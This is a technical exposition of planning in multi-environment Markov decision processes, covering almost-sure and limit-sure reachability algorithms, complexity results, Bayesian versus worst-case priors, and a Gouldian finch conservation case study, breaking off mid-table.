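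The probabilities in the enlarged model still depend on the hidden environment, so Raskin's description of it as a standard MDP is slightly too simple. Suppose an agent can push a stuck door as often as it likes. In environment 1 a push never opens the door, and in environment 2 it opens the door half the time. A push can fail in both environments, so K stays {1, 2} while the door is closed. If the planner merged the two environments into one MDP containing every transition that either allows, repeated pushing would eventually open the door with probability 1 in the merged model, even though it never opens the door in environment 1.

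The planner therefore has to solve one ordinary MDP per environment, all on the same set of pairs. An algorithm by Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, works as follows for reachability:

1. For each environment i, find the pairs with i in K from which the agent could reach the target with probability 1 if it knew that i was true.
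2. Delete every pair that fails this test for some i in its K. Also delete every action that could lead to a deleted pair in any environment still in K.
3. Repeat both steps on what is left, until there is nothing more to delete.

If the starting pair survives, the agent can win by choosing uniformly at random among the surviving actions, which never lead to a deleted pair. From every surviving pair, some sequence of surviving actions has a positive chance of reaching the target in the true environment, and the agent chooses that sequence with at least some fixed probability. Because the agent can keep trying, it eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

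Now suppose the agent can also pull the door, which opens it half the time in environment 1 and never in environment 2. Both actions survive, and mixing them opens the door with probability 1 in either environment, although the agent learns nothing until the door opens. A policy that depends only on the pair (s, K) and doesn't randomise would push forever or pull forever, because it needs extra memory to alternate. So an agent aiming at almost-sure success sometimes needs either randomisation or memory beyond s and K, and either one is enough.

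### A test that costs the goal

The smallest K is not always the best one to aim for. Suppose two paths lead from the start to the goal. In environment 1 there is a deep hole in the left path, and in environment 2 the hole is in the right path instead. The agent can see both paths from a lookout beside the start.

| First action | If the hole is on the left | If the hole is on the right |
|---|---|---|
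| Take the left path | In the hole, K = {1} | At the goal, K = {2} |
| Take the right path | At the goal, K = {1} | In the hole, K = {2} |
| Climb the lookout | Sees the hole on the left, K = {1} | Sees the hole on the right, K = {2} |

All three actions identify the environment immediately, but the first two may leave the agent trapped at the bottom of a hole. An agent that chose actions based only on how informative they are would have no reason to prefer the lookout.

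The deletion method handles this without a separate rule for gathering information. The target is unreachable from the pair (hole, {1}), so the pair fails in step 1 and step 2 removes the action "take the left path" at the start. Step 2 also removes "take the right path", because the pair (hole, {2}) fails in the same way. Only the lookout remains, and after it the agent takes the clear path. Without a lookout, no action would survive at the start, and the algorithm would correctly report that no policy is certain to succeed, even though each environment has a one-step solution.

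Grid, one of the benchmarks below, has the same trap. Stepping into a hidden hole reveals the hole's location but makes the goal unreachable. The planner can avoid such traps because its finite list describes all of them, whereas an agent facing an unbounded class of environments can't count on having such a description.

### Solving small sets first

The full table of pairs can be enormous, but a computer doesn't have to store it all at once. Pairs with the same K form a layer. The agent can move around within a layer, and it can leave only through a revealing transition to a smaller K, after which it never returns. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) use this to solve the problem recursively. To find out whether the agent can win from state s with consistent set K, the algorithm does the following:

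- It builds the layer for K, which has at most |S| states, and lists the exits, the revealing transitions that lead out of it.
- For each exit to a state s′ with a smaller set K′, it calls itself to find out whether the agent can win from s′ with K′. It keeps the answer, one bit, and erases the rest of the calculation.
- It treats the winning exits as targets and the losing ones as dead ends, and solves the layer.

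When K has one member, the layer is an ordinary MDP with no exits. In the code game, the recursion goes from the set of all four codes to pairs of codes and then to single codes.

Each recursive call works on a strictly smaller set than its caller, so at most |I| calls are open at any moment. Each open call needs memory for one layer and one bit per exit, and there are at most |S|²·|A| exits. The total memory is therefore polynomial in the input size, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

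The algorithm can be slow because it erases the answers to smaller problems and may have to solve the same one repeatedly. Suilen and colleagues bound the running time by (|S|²·|A|)^|I| times a polynomial. With ten states, four actions and four environments, the first factor is about 26 billion, although the whole table has at most 160 pairs. They call the bound conservative, and a practical program would store as many answers as it can.

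If the number of environments is fixed in advance, 2^|I| is a constant, though possibly a very large one. The table then grows linearly with the number of states, and the deletion method runs in polynomial time.

### Why the general problem is hard

Nobody expects a polynomial-time method that works for any number of environments, because MEMDPs can encode quantified Boolean formulas, and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. A quantified Boolean formula has the form "there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂, and so on, all these clauses are true", where each variable is true or false and each clause is a list of alternatives such as "x₁ or not y₂".

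Van der Vegt and colleagues turn the formula into a game with one environment per clause. The agent chooses the values of the x variables and fair coin flips determine those of the y variables, in the order the formula lists them. In the environment for a given clause, the agent wins as soon as some value makes that clause true, and loses if the clause is still false once every variable has a value.

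The agent doesn't know which clause counts. To win with probability 1 in every environment, it has to choose the x values so that every clause becomes true however the coins fall. It can do this exactly when the formula is true. While the game continues, K is the set of clauses that are not yet true.

The clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" together mean that x and y differ. If the coin sets y first, the agent sees y, sets x to the opposite value and wins in both environments. If the agent has to choose x first, the coin matches it half the time, which makes one of the clauses false, and the agent loses in the environment for that clause. So the formula "for every y there is an x that satisfies both clauses" is true, but "there is an x that satisfies both clauses for every y" is false.

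The game is only about as large as the formula, so the MEMDP problem is PSPACE-hard. The game has no cycles, and each run ends in a win or a loss after a fixed number of steps. The hardness therefore does not depend on long waits or rare events.

The problem is hard because a single policy must be guaranteed to succeed in every environment. Suilen and colleagues point out that if the agent only needs a nonzero chance of success in each environment, it can pick an environment at random and follow a policy that works there. A planner then only needs to check the environments one by one.

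Separate policies are also much easier to find. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024), in *Policies Grow on Trees*, consider a delivery robot that scans a room when it enters, so that it knows where the chairs are before it moves. In one of their test problems, their program grouped similar MDPs and found 246 policies that cover 94 million MDPs in under half an hour. Solving the MDPs one at a time covered 3.7% of them in a day. Finding a single policy for an explicit list of MDPs is NP-complete even if the policy may look only at the current state, which prevents it from learning from its history.

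### Policies that need a large memory

Van der Vegt and colleagues also prove that a winning policy may need a memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. In a repetition game, for example, a screen shows n bits one after another, and the agent then has to type them back from memory. There are 2n environments, one for each position and each value of the bit there. In the environment for position 3 and value 1, the third bit is always 1, the other bits are random, and the agent loses only if it types the third bit wrongly.

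Once the screen has shown all the bits, K contains one environment for each position, and the agent cannot tell which position counts. To be certain of winning, it has to type the whole string correctly. If two different strings left its memory in the same state, it would type the same answer to both, and at least one answer would be wrong at a position that might count. It therefore needs 2ⁿ memory states for n bits, or 1,024 for ten.

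An agent needs only one bit per environment to store K, so ten bits are enough for 1,024 possible values. But a policy written out as a table, with a row for every K, is exponentially large. The recursive algorithm stays within polynomial space because it only returns yes or no and never writes out that table.

### From two environments to any number

In 2014, Raskin and Sankur showed that the two-environment case can be solved in polynomial time for reachability, safety and parity objectives. With two candidates, the recursion has only one step, because any revealing transition rules out one of them and leaves an ordinary MDP. Their algorithm marks each revealing transition as a win or a loss, removes the states from which the agent could lose its chance of reaching the target, and then mixes a policy that works in one environment with a policy that works in the other.

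The 2023 paper by van der Vegt and colleagues extended this to any number of environments, but only for reachability. Suilen and colleagues later covered Rabin objectives, which include parity objectives. A Rabin objective is a list of pairs of state sets, B and C. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it eventually stays in B forever and visits C infinitely often.

The extension was not routine, because the usual method for Rabin objectives fails when there are several environments. Suilen and colleagues give a small counterexample. The agent starts in state 1 and has only one action. In environment 1, it stays in state 1 forever. In environment 2, it moves to state 2 with probability 1/2 at each step and stays there once it arrives. The objective is to end up permanently in either state, which is certain to happen in both environments.

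The usual method finds states from which the agent can satisfy one alternative with probability 1, then checks whether the agent can reach them. State 1 fails for the first alternative because of environment 2 and for the second because of environment 1. The agent is also not sure to reach state 2, so the method wrongly reports that the agent cannot succeed. Suilen and colleagues repair the method by working within one layer at a time and counting every winning exit as a success for all the alternatives. The move to state 2 is such an exit because it reveals environment 2, so the first alternative now succeeds in both environments.

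With this repair, the almost-sure problem for Rabin objectives is PSPACE-complete in MEMDPs but undecidable in POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues later found a simpler characterisation for parity objectives that also gives a polynomial-space algorithm.

### How it performs

Van der Vegt and colleagues tested their approach in a program called PaGE, built on the model checker Storm. PaGE explores the table of pairs gradually and can get an answer from a partial table by treating the unexplored pairs first as losses and then as wins. If the agent can win from the start even when those pairs count as losses, a winning policy exists. If it cannot win even when they count as wins, no winning policy exists.

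The experiments compared PaGE with two programs for POMDPs. One tracks beliefs, and the other uses a logic solver to look for larger and larger policies, so it can find a policy but cannot prove that none exists. Each run had 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory on a 3 GHz processor. The times below are in seconds, and the two PaGE columns differ only in which pairs the program explores first.

| Problem | Environments | States | PaGE, default order | PaGE, other order | Belief method | Logic solver |
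|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 39 | 152 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 121.3 |
| Grid | 199 | 474 | Out of memory | 6.4 | Out of memory | Out of time |
| Catch | 256 | 14,641 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 16.2 | Out of time |
| Frogger | 20 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Out of memory | 3.9 |
| Frogger | 99 | 4,000 | 6.1 | 5.9 | Out of time | Out of time |
| Exp | 20 | 43 | 197.6 | 131.4 | 217.6 | Out of time |
| Exp | 24 | 51 | Out of memory | Out of time | Out of memory | Out of time |
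| Mastermind, one guess too few | 27 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Not applicable |
| Mastermind, one guess too few | 81 | 21 | 38.6 | 41.1 | Out of memory | Not applicable |

Mastermind is a larger version of the code-breaking game. With 81 possible codes and 21 states, the full table could have about 5 × 10²⁵ pairs. PaGE built a model with fewer than 300,000 states and proved that no policy is certain to win.

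PaGE was faster than the belief method on most problems, but took four times as long on Catch. Its results also depended heavily on the order of exploration, for example on the larger Grid problem. Van der Vegt and colleagues designed the benchmarks, basing them on problems in earlier papers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how PaGE would perform on practical problems.

The number of environments and states is a poor predictor of difficulty. PaGE solved the Frogger problem with 99 environments and 4,000 states in about six seconds, but no method solved the Exp problem with 24 environments and 51 states. The running time depends mostly on how many pairs a program has to explore before it reaches an answer.

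## Guessing the makeup of a deck: observations that only shift the odds

Bordais and Raskin's running example is a card game in which the agent can never eliminate a candidate environment, unlike the code-breaking game, where it wins by eliminating codes. A deck contains two kinds of card, 1s and 2s. In environment 1, two thirds of the cards are 1s, and in environment 2, two thirds are 2s. The agent can draw a card, look at it and shuffle it back in as many times as it likes. It then guesses which kind is in the majority, and it loses if it never guesses.

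This is the lamp with the 2/3 and 1/3 frequencies in another form, so the agent can make success limit-sure but not almost-sure.

To use the evidence of the cards, the agent keeps a belief b, where b(i) is the weight of environment i, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the drawn card in that environment, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

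b′(i) = b(i) · Pᵢ(card) / ( sum over j of b(j) · Pⱼ(card) ).

A 1 is twice as likely in environment 1 as in environment 2, so each 1 doubles the odds of environment 1 and each 2 halves them. After n₁ draws of a 1 and n₂ draws of a 2, the agent has multiplied its starting odds by 2 to the power n₁ − n₂. The change in odds depends only on the lead of one card over the other, not on the order or total number of draws. Starting from even odds, a lead of seven gives odds of 128 to 1. No lead, however large, reduces the weight of either environment to zero.

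### How many draws are enough

Suppose the agent makes a fixed number n of draws and guesses the majority. It errs only if the share of the right card falls from its average of 2/3 to 1/2 or less. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−n/18), half the lamp's bound of 2·exp(−n/18), which covered deviations in both directions. So 83 draws are enough for 99% reliability in both environments. This bound is cautious, since an exact calculation shows that fewer than 50 draws are enough.

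The agent can do better by deciding when to stop based on the cards it has drawn. If it draws until one kind leads by seven, it errs with probability 1/129, or 0.8%, in either environment, and needs only about 21 draws on average. Most decks can be identified early, and the agent takes extra draws only when the cards drawn so far are evenly balanced.

This takes longer when the environments differ less. In the duplicate-card game from the previous section, the agent draws the duplicated card with probability 2/53 instead of 1/53. That difference is 1/53, compared with 1/3 for the two-card deck. The same inequality now gives a bound of exp(−n/5,618), so telling the two frequencies apart takes about 300 times as many draws.

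### Finding the places where an agent can learn

In a card game it is obvious where the evidence comes from, but an algorithm working on a large model has to find the sources of evidence itself. Chatterjee and colleagues look for end-components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can stay indefinitely and get from any state to any other. The loop of drawing and reshuffling is one. It is *common* because it is an end-component in both environments, and *distinguishing* because some transition in it has different probabilities in the two.

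Inside a distinguishing common end-component, the agent can sample that transition repeatedly to gather any amount of evidence. With more than two environments, a single transition may separate them only into groups. If a third deck with equal numbers of 1s and 2s is also possible, the algorithm can use the frequency of 1s to separate environment 1 from the other two. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed from such a component with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if and only if it can do so for each group separately, so the algorithm can split the problem into two smaller ones.

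Sometimes the evidence is that something has failed to happen. Suppose the agent can't pull the stuck door from the previous section, which opens on half of all pushes in environment 2 and on none in environment 1. The agent can also climb through a window, which leads to the goal in environment 1 but sets off an alarm in environment 2, causing the agent to lose. The agent should push the door up to ten times and use the window if the door is still shut. It then always succeeds in environment 1, and in environment 2 it fails only if all ten pushes fail, which has probability 1/1,024.

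Pushing forever keeps the agent in front of the door in environment 1 but almost surely gets it through the door in environment 2, so the component is not common to both. The longer the expected exit fails to occur, the less likely environment 2 becomes, although K never changes. The method depends on pushing being harmless in environment 1, where the agent can still use the window afterwards. With many environments, Chatterjee and colleagues explain, the difficulty is to find an order in which the agent can discard them. Their algorithm does this as follows:

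1. For each revealing transition, solve the problem for the smaller set of environments that remains, and mark the transition as a win or a loss.
2. For each distinguishing common end-component, split the environments into two groups and solve the problem for each. If the agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success in both, mark the component as a win.
3. For each environment i, find the states from which the agent could succeed with probability 1 if i were true, without ever spoiling its chances in the other environments. Mark these states as wins too.
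4. Check whether the agent can reach a win with probability 1 in every environment.

Step 3 covers pushing the door, which succeeds with probability 1 if environment 2 is true and leaves the window available in case environment 1 is true. As in the algorithm for almost-sure success, each recursive call involves fewer environments than the one before, so polynomial memory is enough.

### One draw only

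Now suppose the agent can draw only once before it guesses. It has four deterministic policies. Here b is the prior weight on environment 1.

| Policy | Wins in environment 1 | Wins in environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 1 | 0 | b |
| Always guess 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 − b |
| Guess the card drawn | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Guess the other card | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Bordais and Raskin work through Bayes' rule for a prior of 1/4 on environment 1 and 3/4 on environment 2. If the agent draws a 2, the new weight of environment 2 is

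(3/4 · 2/3) / (1/4 · 1/3 + 3/4 · 2/3) = 6/7,

and if it draws a 1, the new weight is

(3/4 · 1/3) / (1/4 · 2/3 + 3/4 · 1/3) = 3/5.

Environment 2 is more likely in both cases, so a Bayesian agent guesses 2 whatever it draws, and the draw doesn't help it. It wins with probability 3/4 on average but never wins in environment 1. A cautious agent guesses the card it drew and wins with probability 2/3 in either environment. Its average is 1/12 lower than the Bayesian agent's, but its worst-case probability of winning is 2/3 instead of 0. The next section discusses whether an agent should trust a prior enough to prefer the Bayesian policy.

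The evidence becomes useful to the Bayesian agent with a second draw. Two 1s change the odds of environment 1 from 1 : 3 to 4 : 3, so the agent now guesses 1 after two 1s and 2 otherwise. It wins with probability 4/9 in environment 1 and 8/9 in environment 2, for an average of 7/9.

### When the choice of prior stops mattering

The two agents behave more and more alike as the number of draws grows. The Bayesian's prior of 1/4 and 3/4 favors environment 2, but the draws outweigh it once the 1s lead by two. In environment 1, that lead grows by an average of one every three draws, so the prior hardly matters after 83 draws.

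The general result of Bordais and Raskin, that the two treatments agree about near-certain success under any prior that excludes no environment, rests on a single inequality. Let fᵢ be the probability that a policy fails in environment i, and let F be its average probability of failure, the sum of b(i)·fᵢ. No term of this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and therefore

fᵢ ≤ F / b(i).

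With a weight of 1/4 on environment 1, the agent fails there at most four times as often as it does on average. In the game with one draw, the Bayesian's average failure rate is 1/4, so the bound for environment 1 is 4 · 1/4 = 1. The Bayesian does fail there every time.

The condition on the prior is necessary. If the prior gives environment 1 zero weight, "always guess 2" has an average of 1 but loses whenever environment 1 is true.

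### The least favourable prior

For other probabilities of success, the prior matters. In the game with one draw, for example, the best average the agent can reach is the largest entry in the last column of the table of policies, which is max(b, 1 − b, 2/3).

| Prior weight on environment 1 | Best policy | Prior value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always guess 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | Always guess 2 | 3/4 |
| 1/3 | Always guess 2, or guess the card drawn | 2/3 |
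| 1/2 | Guess the card drawn | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Always guess 1, or guess the card drawn | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | Always guess 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | Always guess 1 | 1 |

The lowest prior value is 2/3, which equals the worst-case value. A least favourable prior is one that gives the lowest prior value, and here every prior from 1/3 to 2/3 does.

Bordais and Raskin prove this equality for all parity objectives. Half of the proof, already seen in the code-breaking game, is that a policy's lowest result is never above its average, so the worst-case value cannot exceed any prior value.

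The other half uses a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the environment. If the opponent has to announce a prior first, the agent can respond with the best policy for it, so the opponent's best choice is a least favourable prior. If the agent has to announce its policy first, the opponent responds with the worst environment for that policy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever side goes first, as long as both may randomise. Von Neumann proved this for games where both sides have finitely many options. The agent has infinitely many policies, but a later generalisation needs only one finite side, and the list of environments is finite.

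The minimax theorem lets the agent draw a whole policy by lottery before the game starts, whereas a policy as defined here randomises one action at a time. Bordais and Raskin close this gap by showing how to turn any such lottery into a single policy. After each history, the new policy weights each policy in the lottery by its original probability times the probability that it would have chosen the actions taken so far, then mixes their next actions in those proportions. The probability of the observed states given those actions depends on the environment, but this factor is the same for every policy in the lottery and cancels out, so the agent can compute the mixture without knowing which environment it is in.

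### Why the cautious agent may have to randomise

A cautious agent does not need to randomise in the symmetric game, because guessing the card drawn does equally well in both environments. Bordais and Raskin also consider an uneven pair of decks. In environment 1, the deck has three 1s and two 2s, and in environment 2 it has one 1 and three 2s. Guessing the card drawn now wins with probability 3/5 in environment 1 and 3/4 in environment 2, so this strategy guarantees only 3/5.

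The agent can trade some of its surplus in environment 2 for a better result in environment 1. Suppose that after drawing a 2 it nevertheless guesses 1 with probability y. It then wins with probability

- 3/5 + (2/5)·y in environment 1, and
- (3/4)·(1 − y) in environment 2.

These are equal when y = 3/23, where both are 15/23, or about 0.652. No policy can guarantee more, because 15/23 is also the best average a Bayesian agent can achieve with a prior weight of 15/23 on environment 1. With that prior, an agent that draws a 2 finds the two environments equally likely. Bordais and Raskin give 2/3 as the value of this game and 5/6 as the least favourable weight on environment 1, but these figures cannot be right, because with that prior an agent that always guesses 1 wins 5/6 of the time on average, which is more than 2/3.

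Under the least favourable prior in this game, "always guess 1" and "guess the card drawn" both average 15/23, so a Bayesian can choose either. But "always guess 1" guarantees 0 and "guess the card drawn" guarantees 3/5, while only the right mixture of the two guarantees 15/23.

The cautious agent also has to stick to the mixture after it sees the card. K is still {1, 2} after the draw, so an agent that worked out the worst case again then would toss a fair coin instead. This conflict comes up again in the section on infra-Bayesianism.

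### Dropping environments that have become unlikely

With one draw, the agent has four policies to compare. In Bordais and Raskin's full version of the game, there is a probability α after each draw that the agent must guess immediately. Otherwise, it may draw again. When α = 1, the agent gets only one draw. When α is smaller, it should keep drawing until it has to guess, since another card can only help. Starting from an even prior, it wins with probability 0.815 if α is 1/10, and 0.964 if α is 1/100.

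The number of draws is now unlimited, so the agent could reach infinitely many beliefs, and a planner cannot list them all. Bordais and Raskin's algorithm relies on three facts to approximate the prior value with a finite number of beliefs.

First, similar priors have similar values. If the planner moves a weight w from one environment to another, each policy's average probability of success changes by at most w, because the probability in each environment lies between 0 and 1. The planner can therefore delete an environment with a weight of 0.01 and change each average by at most 0.01.

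The second is that the belief changes only when the agent takes an action whose outcome probabilities differ between environments. The rest of the time, the agent is effectively in an ordinary MDP.

The third, which took the most work to prove, is that after enough of these informative actions, the weight of at least one environment has almost certainly fallen close to zero. In the deck game, each draw adds 1 to the majority card's lead with probability 2/3 and subtracts 1 with probability 1/3, so the lead grows by 1/3 per draw on average. Bordais and Raskin show that every informative action shifts the evidence toward the truth on average, by an amount that cannot be arbitrarily small. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because an agent that chooses its actions based on earlier results does not produce independent samples. Bordais and Raskin therefore adapt the inequality's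 proof to cover any policy.

For |I| environments and an allowed error of γ, the algorithm keeps a counter of how many informative actions it has left to consider.

1. If only one environment is left, solve the ordinary MDP.
2. If some environment has a weight of at most γ/(3|I|), or the counter has reached zero, delete the least likely environment, give its weight to another one, and start again with the smaller set.
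3. Otherwise, for each informative action and each state it may lead to, update the belief, lower the counter by one, and call the algorithm again to estimate the value from there. If the observation has ruled out an environment completely, reset the counter instead.
4. Replace each informative action by a lottery that wins with the average of the values from step 3, weighted by how likely each next state is. The remaining actions have the same probabilities in every environment, so the result is an ordinary MDP. Solve it.

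In the deck game with an allowed error of 0.06, the algorithm deletes an environment once its weight is 0.01 or less. From an even prior, the less likely environment has a weight of 1/65 (about 0.015) when one card leads by six, and 1/129 (about 0.008) when it leads by seven. The algorithm therefore treats a lead of seven as certainty. This leaves thirteen undecided beliefs, one for each lead from six more 1s than 2s to six more 2s than 1s, including a tie.

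### What the approximation costs

The algorithm needs memory for one chain of recursive calls at a time, and the length of the chain depends on how many informative actions the agent may need. This number can be very large when two environments are nearly alike. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about 2.3 million draws for telling a deck with 50.1% 1s from one with 49.9% with 99% reliability. Changing the shares to 50.01% and 49.99% multiplies this bound by 100 but adds only one digit to each number in the input.

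The result therefore depends on the notation for the probabilities in the input. In the usual notation, the approximation takes exponential memory, which puts the problem in EXPSPACE. In unary notation, where the number 1,000 takes a thousand marks, the input is long enough to match the number of draws, so polynomial memory suffices.

The same algorithm can approximate the worst-case value. By the minimax equality, this is the lowest value over all priors, so the algorithm computes the value for each prior on a fine grid and takes the minimum. Nearby priors have similar values, so using a grid adds little error. The algorithm can reuse the same memory for each prior, which keeps the problem in the same complexity class. The earlier method of Chatterjee and colleagues needed doubly exponential memory because it searched directly for a policy, which could be enormous.

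With two environments, the planner can find the minimum prior value without a grid by repeatedly comparing two priors and discarding the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum. This works because each policy's average is a straight line when plotted against b, and the prior value is the highest of these lines at each point, so its curve never rises and then falls. Each evaluation can still be slow. Bordais and Raskin show that the NP-hardness of the worst-case problem also applies to the prior value, even in unary notation, and Raskin notes that the exact complexity is still unsettled.

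### Why it matters that the deck never changes

No such algorithm can exist for POMDPs in general. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that no algorithm can always distinguish a POMDP in which the agent can reach its target with probability above 2/3 from one in which that probability is below 1/3.

The step that deletes unlikely environments can fail if the deck may change between draws. Suppose that a dealer secretly swaps the two decks with probability 1/10 before each draw. Even an agent that knew which deck was on the table would be only 90% sure of it before the next draw. A card in favour of that deck would then raise the odds from 9 : 1 to 18 : 1, so the weight of the other deck never falls below 1/19, or about 5%, however many cards the agent draws. With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm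 would never delete an environment, and old draws would gradually lose their value as evidence. This game is still easy to analyse, but in general the agent can lose information as fast as it gains it, and the planner has no point at which it can safely stop the calculation early.

Bordais and Raskin identify the property that prevents this. A *Dirac* belief puts all its weight on one state. A POMDP is Dirac-preserving if an agent that knows the current state for certain will also know the next one, whatever it does and observes. Unlike the game with the dealer, an MEMDP with a prior always has this property, because the hidden environment stays the same and the agent sees everything else.

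Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. It is zero for a Dirac belief and 1 bit for an even choice between two environments. Bordais and Raskin prove that a POMDP is Dirac-preserving exactly when no action increases the expected entropy of any belief. A single observation can still increase it. With the prior of 1/4 and 3/4, the agent starts with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Drawing a 2 lowers this to 0.59, while drawing a 1 raises it to 0.97, because a 1 is evidence for the environment the agent thought less likely. The expected entropy after the draw is 0.75 bits, down from 0.81.

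The entropy condition would be hard to test directly because there are infinitely many beliefs, but a program can easily test the equivalent condition on states by checking every combination of state, action and observation. If the agent's observations show whether it has met the objective, any Dirac-preserving POMDP can be rewritten as an MEMDP with a prior without changing its value, though the new model may be exponentially larger.

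Fijalkow and colleagues discovered the same class independently and call it posterior-deterministic. They give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of reaching a target by exploring the tree of possible beliefs and narrowing the gap between a lower and an upper bound. One of their examples is the Tiger problem, a standard test for POMDP programs, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The agent can listen for the tiger before opening a door, but it may mishear. If opening a door ends the game, the tiger stays where it is throughout, and listening works like drawing cards.

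These limits apply to goals with no deadline. If later rewards count for less and less, a planner can approximate the value in any POMDP, because rewards in the distant future hardly affect the total.

### Exact values

Approximating the value is not always enough to decide whether it meets a threshold. Suppose a planner needs to know whether an agent can guarantee a success rate of at least 2/3, and the true worst-case value is exactly 2/3. An estimate of 0.667 with an error of 0.001 doesn't settle the question, and neither does any more precise estimate. It is still unknown whether some other algorithm can always decide such questions, and Raskin lists the same problem as open for the prior value.

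The difficulty disappears if the game has a fixed number of steps. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that the exact worst-case question is then PSPACE-complete, even when the agent sees the state only partially. A single POMDP with a fixed number of steps is in the same class, so planning against a list of candidate models does not raise the problem's complexity class here.

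For simpler models, whether adding candidate environments makes the problem harder depends on what type of model results when the opponent chooses among them at random. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, compare several types of model with one environment and with many. If the agent observes nothing, as in conformant planning, the random choice gives another model of the same type, with the environment as part of the unknown initial state. The problem is NP-complete with one environment or many. If the agent sees the full state, the random choice gives a different type of model, because the agent cannot see which environment was chosen. Adding candidates then raises the problem's complexity from P to PSPACE-complete.

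## Saving the Gouldian finch when experts disagree: a prior or the worst case

The Gouldian finch is a threatened bird found only in northern Australia. Unsuitable patterns of burning and grazing degrade its habitat, and feral cats hunt it. Managers can act against each threat, but they don't know how the population would respond, and an endangered population is poorly suited to controlled experiments. In such cases, ecologists recommend adaptive management, which means acting, monitoring the results and revising the plan.

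In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) modelled the finches of the Kimberley region as an MEMDP with a prior, which they call a hidden model MDP. The population has two states, a low or a high probability of persisting, and the managers can see which it is in. Each year they choose one of four actions: do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control feral cats, or provide nesting boxes. A year in the high state adds 20 points, a year in the low state adds none, and every action except doing nothing subtracts 5.

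Four experts estimated how likely the population was to change state under each action:

| Expert | Opinion |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Better fire and grazing management gives the finches their best chance |
| 2 | Cat control and nesting boxes both do more good than fire and grazing management |
| 3 | Nesting boxes work best, but the other two measures also help |

The hidden variable is the expert whose model is true. Each expert starts with a weight of 1/4, and the managers update the weights by Bayes' rule after every year. With x for the state of the population and b for the belief, the best policy satisfies

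V(x, b) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + γ · ( sum over x′ of P(x′) · V(x′, b′) ) ].

Here r is this year's points, γ is a discount factor that makes later points count for less, P(x′) is the probability of next year's state averaged over the experts, and b′ is the updated belief. Because the formula includes b′, an action that helps to tell the experts apart is valued for the better decisions it allows later, so the managers need no separate rule for when to experiment.

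The resulting policy starts with fire and grazing management, because experts 1 and 4 agree on it. Chadès and colleagues then simulated what happens when each expert is right. If expert 2 is right, the policy quickly finds the best action. If expert 1 or expert 4 is right, it also finds the best action but has trouble telling which of the two is right, which does no harm. The policy has more difficulty if expert 3 is right. In one simulated run of this case, the managers switched between cat control and fire and grazing management for six years. They at first thought expert 2 was most likely to be right, because expert 3 also expects cat control to work well. They chose nesting boxes in the seventh year and in all but one of the remaining years.

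Even this small model is hard to solve. An exact algorithm ran out of memory when it planned more than five years ahead, so Chadès and colleagues used approximate methods for longer plans. They also proved that the general problem with a deadline is PSPACE-complete.

### Were these the right four models?

Chadès and colleagues assume that one of the experts is right, an assumption they call simplistic. A longer list of models would be more likely to include one close to the truth, but managers who get one observation a year would struggle to tell many models apart. Chadès and colleagues therefore recommend including one model for each management option.

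In 2021, Pascal, Akian and colleagues developed this idea in *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver* and tested it on the finches. In a known model with two states and four actions, a policy only has to name one action for each state, so there are 4² = 16 possible policies. For each policy, their program samples random models in which that policy is best and averages their transition probabilities. This gives sixteen candidate models without help from experts.

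They measured how far each plan's total reward fell short of what a manager who knew the true model could earn:

| True model | Planning with the four experts | Planning with the sixteen generated models |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 78% short | 20% short |
| Expert 3's | 28% short | 4% short |

The comparison with random models favours the generated list, because the program drew the test models from the same distribution it used to build that list. The second row is more surprising, since expert 3's model is on the experts' list but not the generated one. However, a Bayesian plan for the four experts maximises the average result over all of them, which can still mean doing poorly for one. Pascal and colleagues explain that this plan uses nesting boxes only as a last resort, because two of the experts prefer fire and grazing management.

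### The same birds without weights

In 2025, Bovy and colleagues adapted the bird problem to planning without a prior. In their illustration, the population can be low, middling or high, but a survey reports only "low" or "high", so it can misclassify a middling population. The experts may disagree about the effects of an action, the reliability of the survey, or both. Each expert's model is a POMDP, and together the models form a multi-environment POMDP.

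Two of the experts in this illustration disagree about cat control when the population is low:

| | Stays low | Becomes middling | Becomes high | Next survey reports "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from the others, because both experts think a survey reports a middling population as "high" half the time. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights and sees a "high" report raises expert 2's weight to 0.5/0.725, or 69%. A planner without a prior cannot calculate this weight, but can still choose a policy that responds to the surveys and judge it by its lowest expected reward across the experts' models.

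### Two linear programs

Bovy and colleagues find the best such policy by treating the problem as a game in which nature picks a belief over the environments and the agent picks a mixture of policies. The table below shows the total expected points in a made-up example with two experts, A and B, and four policies.

| Policy | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Manage fire and grazing every year | 20 | 0 |
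| Provide nesting boxes every year | 0 | 20 |
| Start with fire and grazing, switch if the population stays low | 16 | 10 |
| Start with nesting boxes, switch if the population stays low | 8 | 18 |

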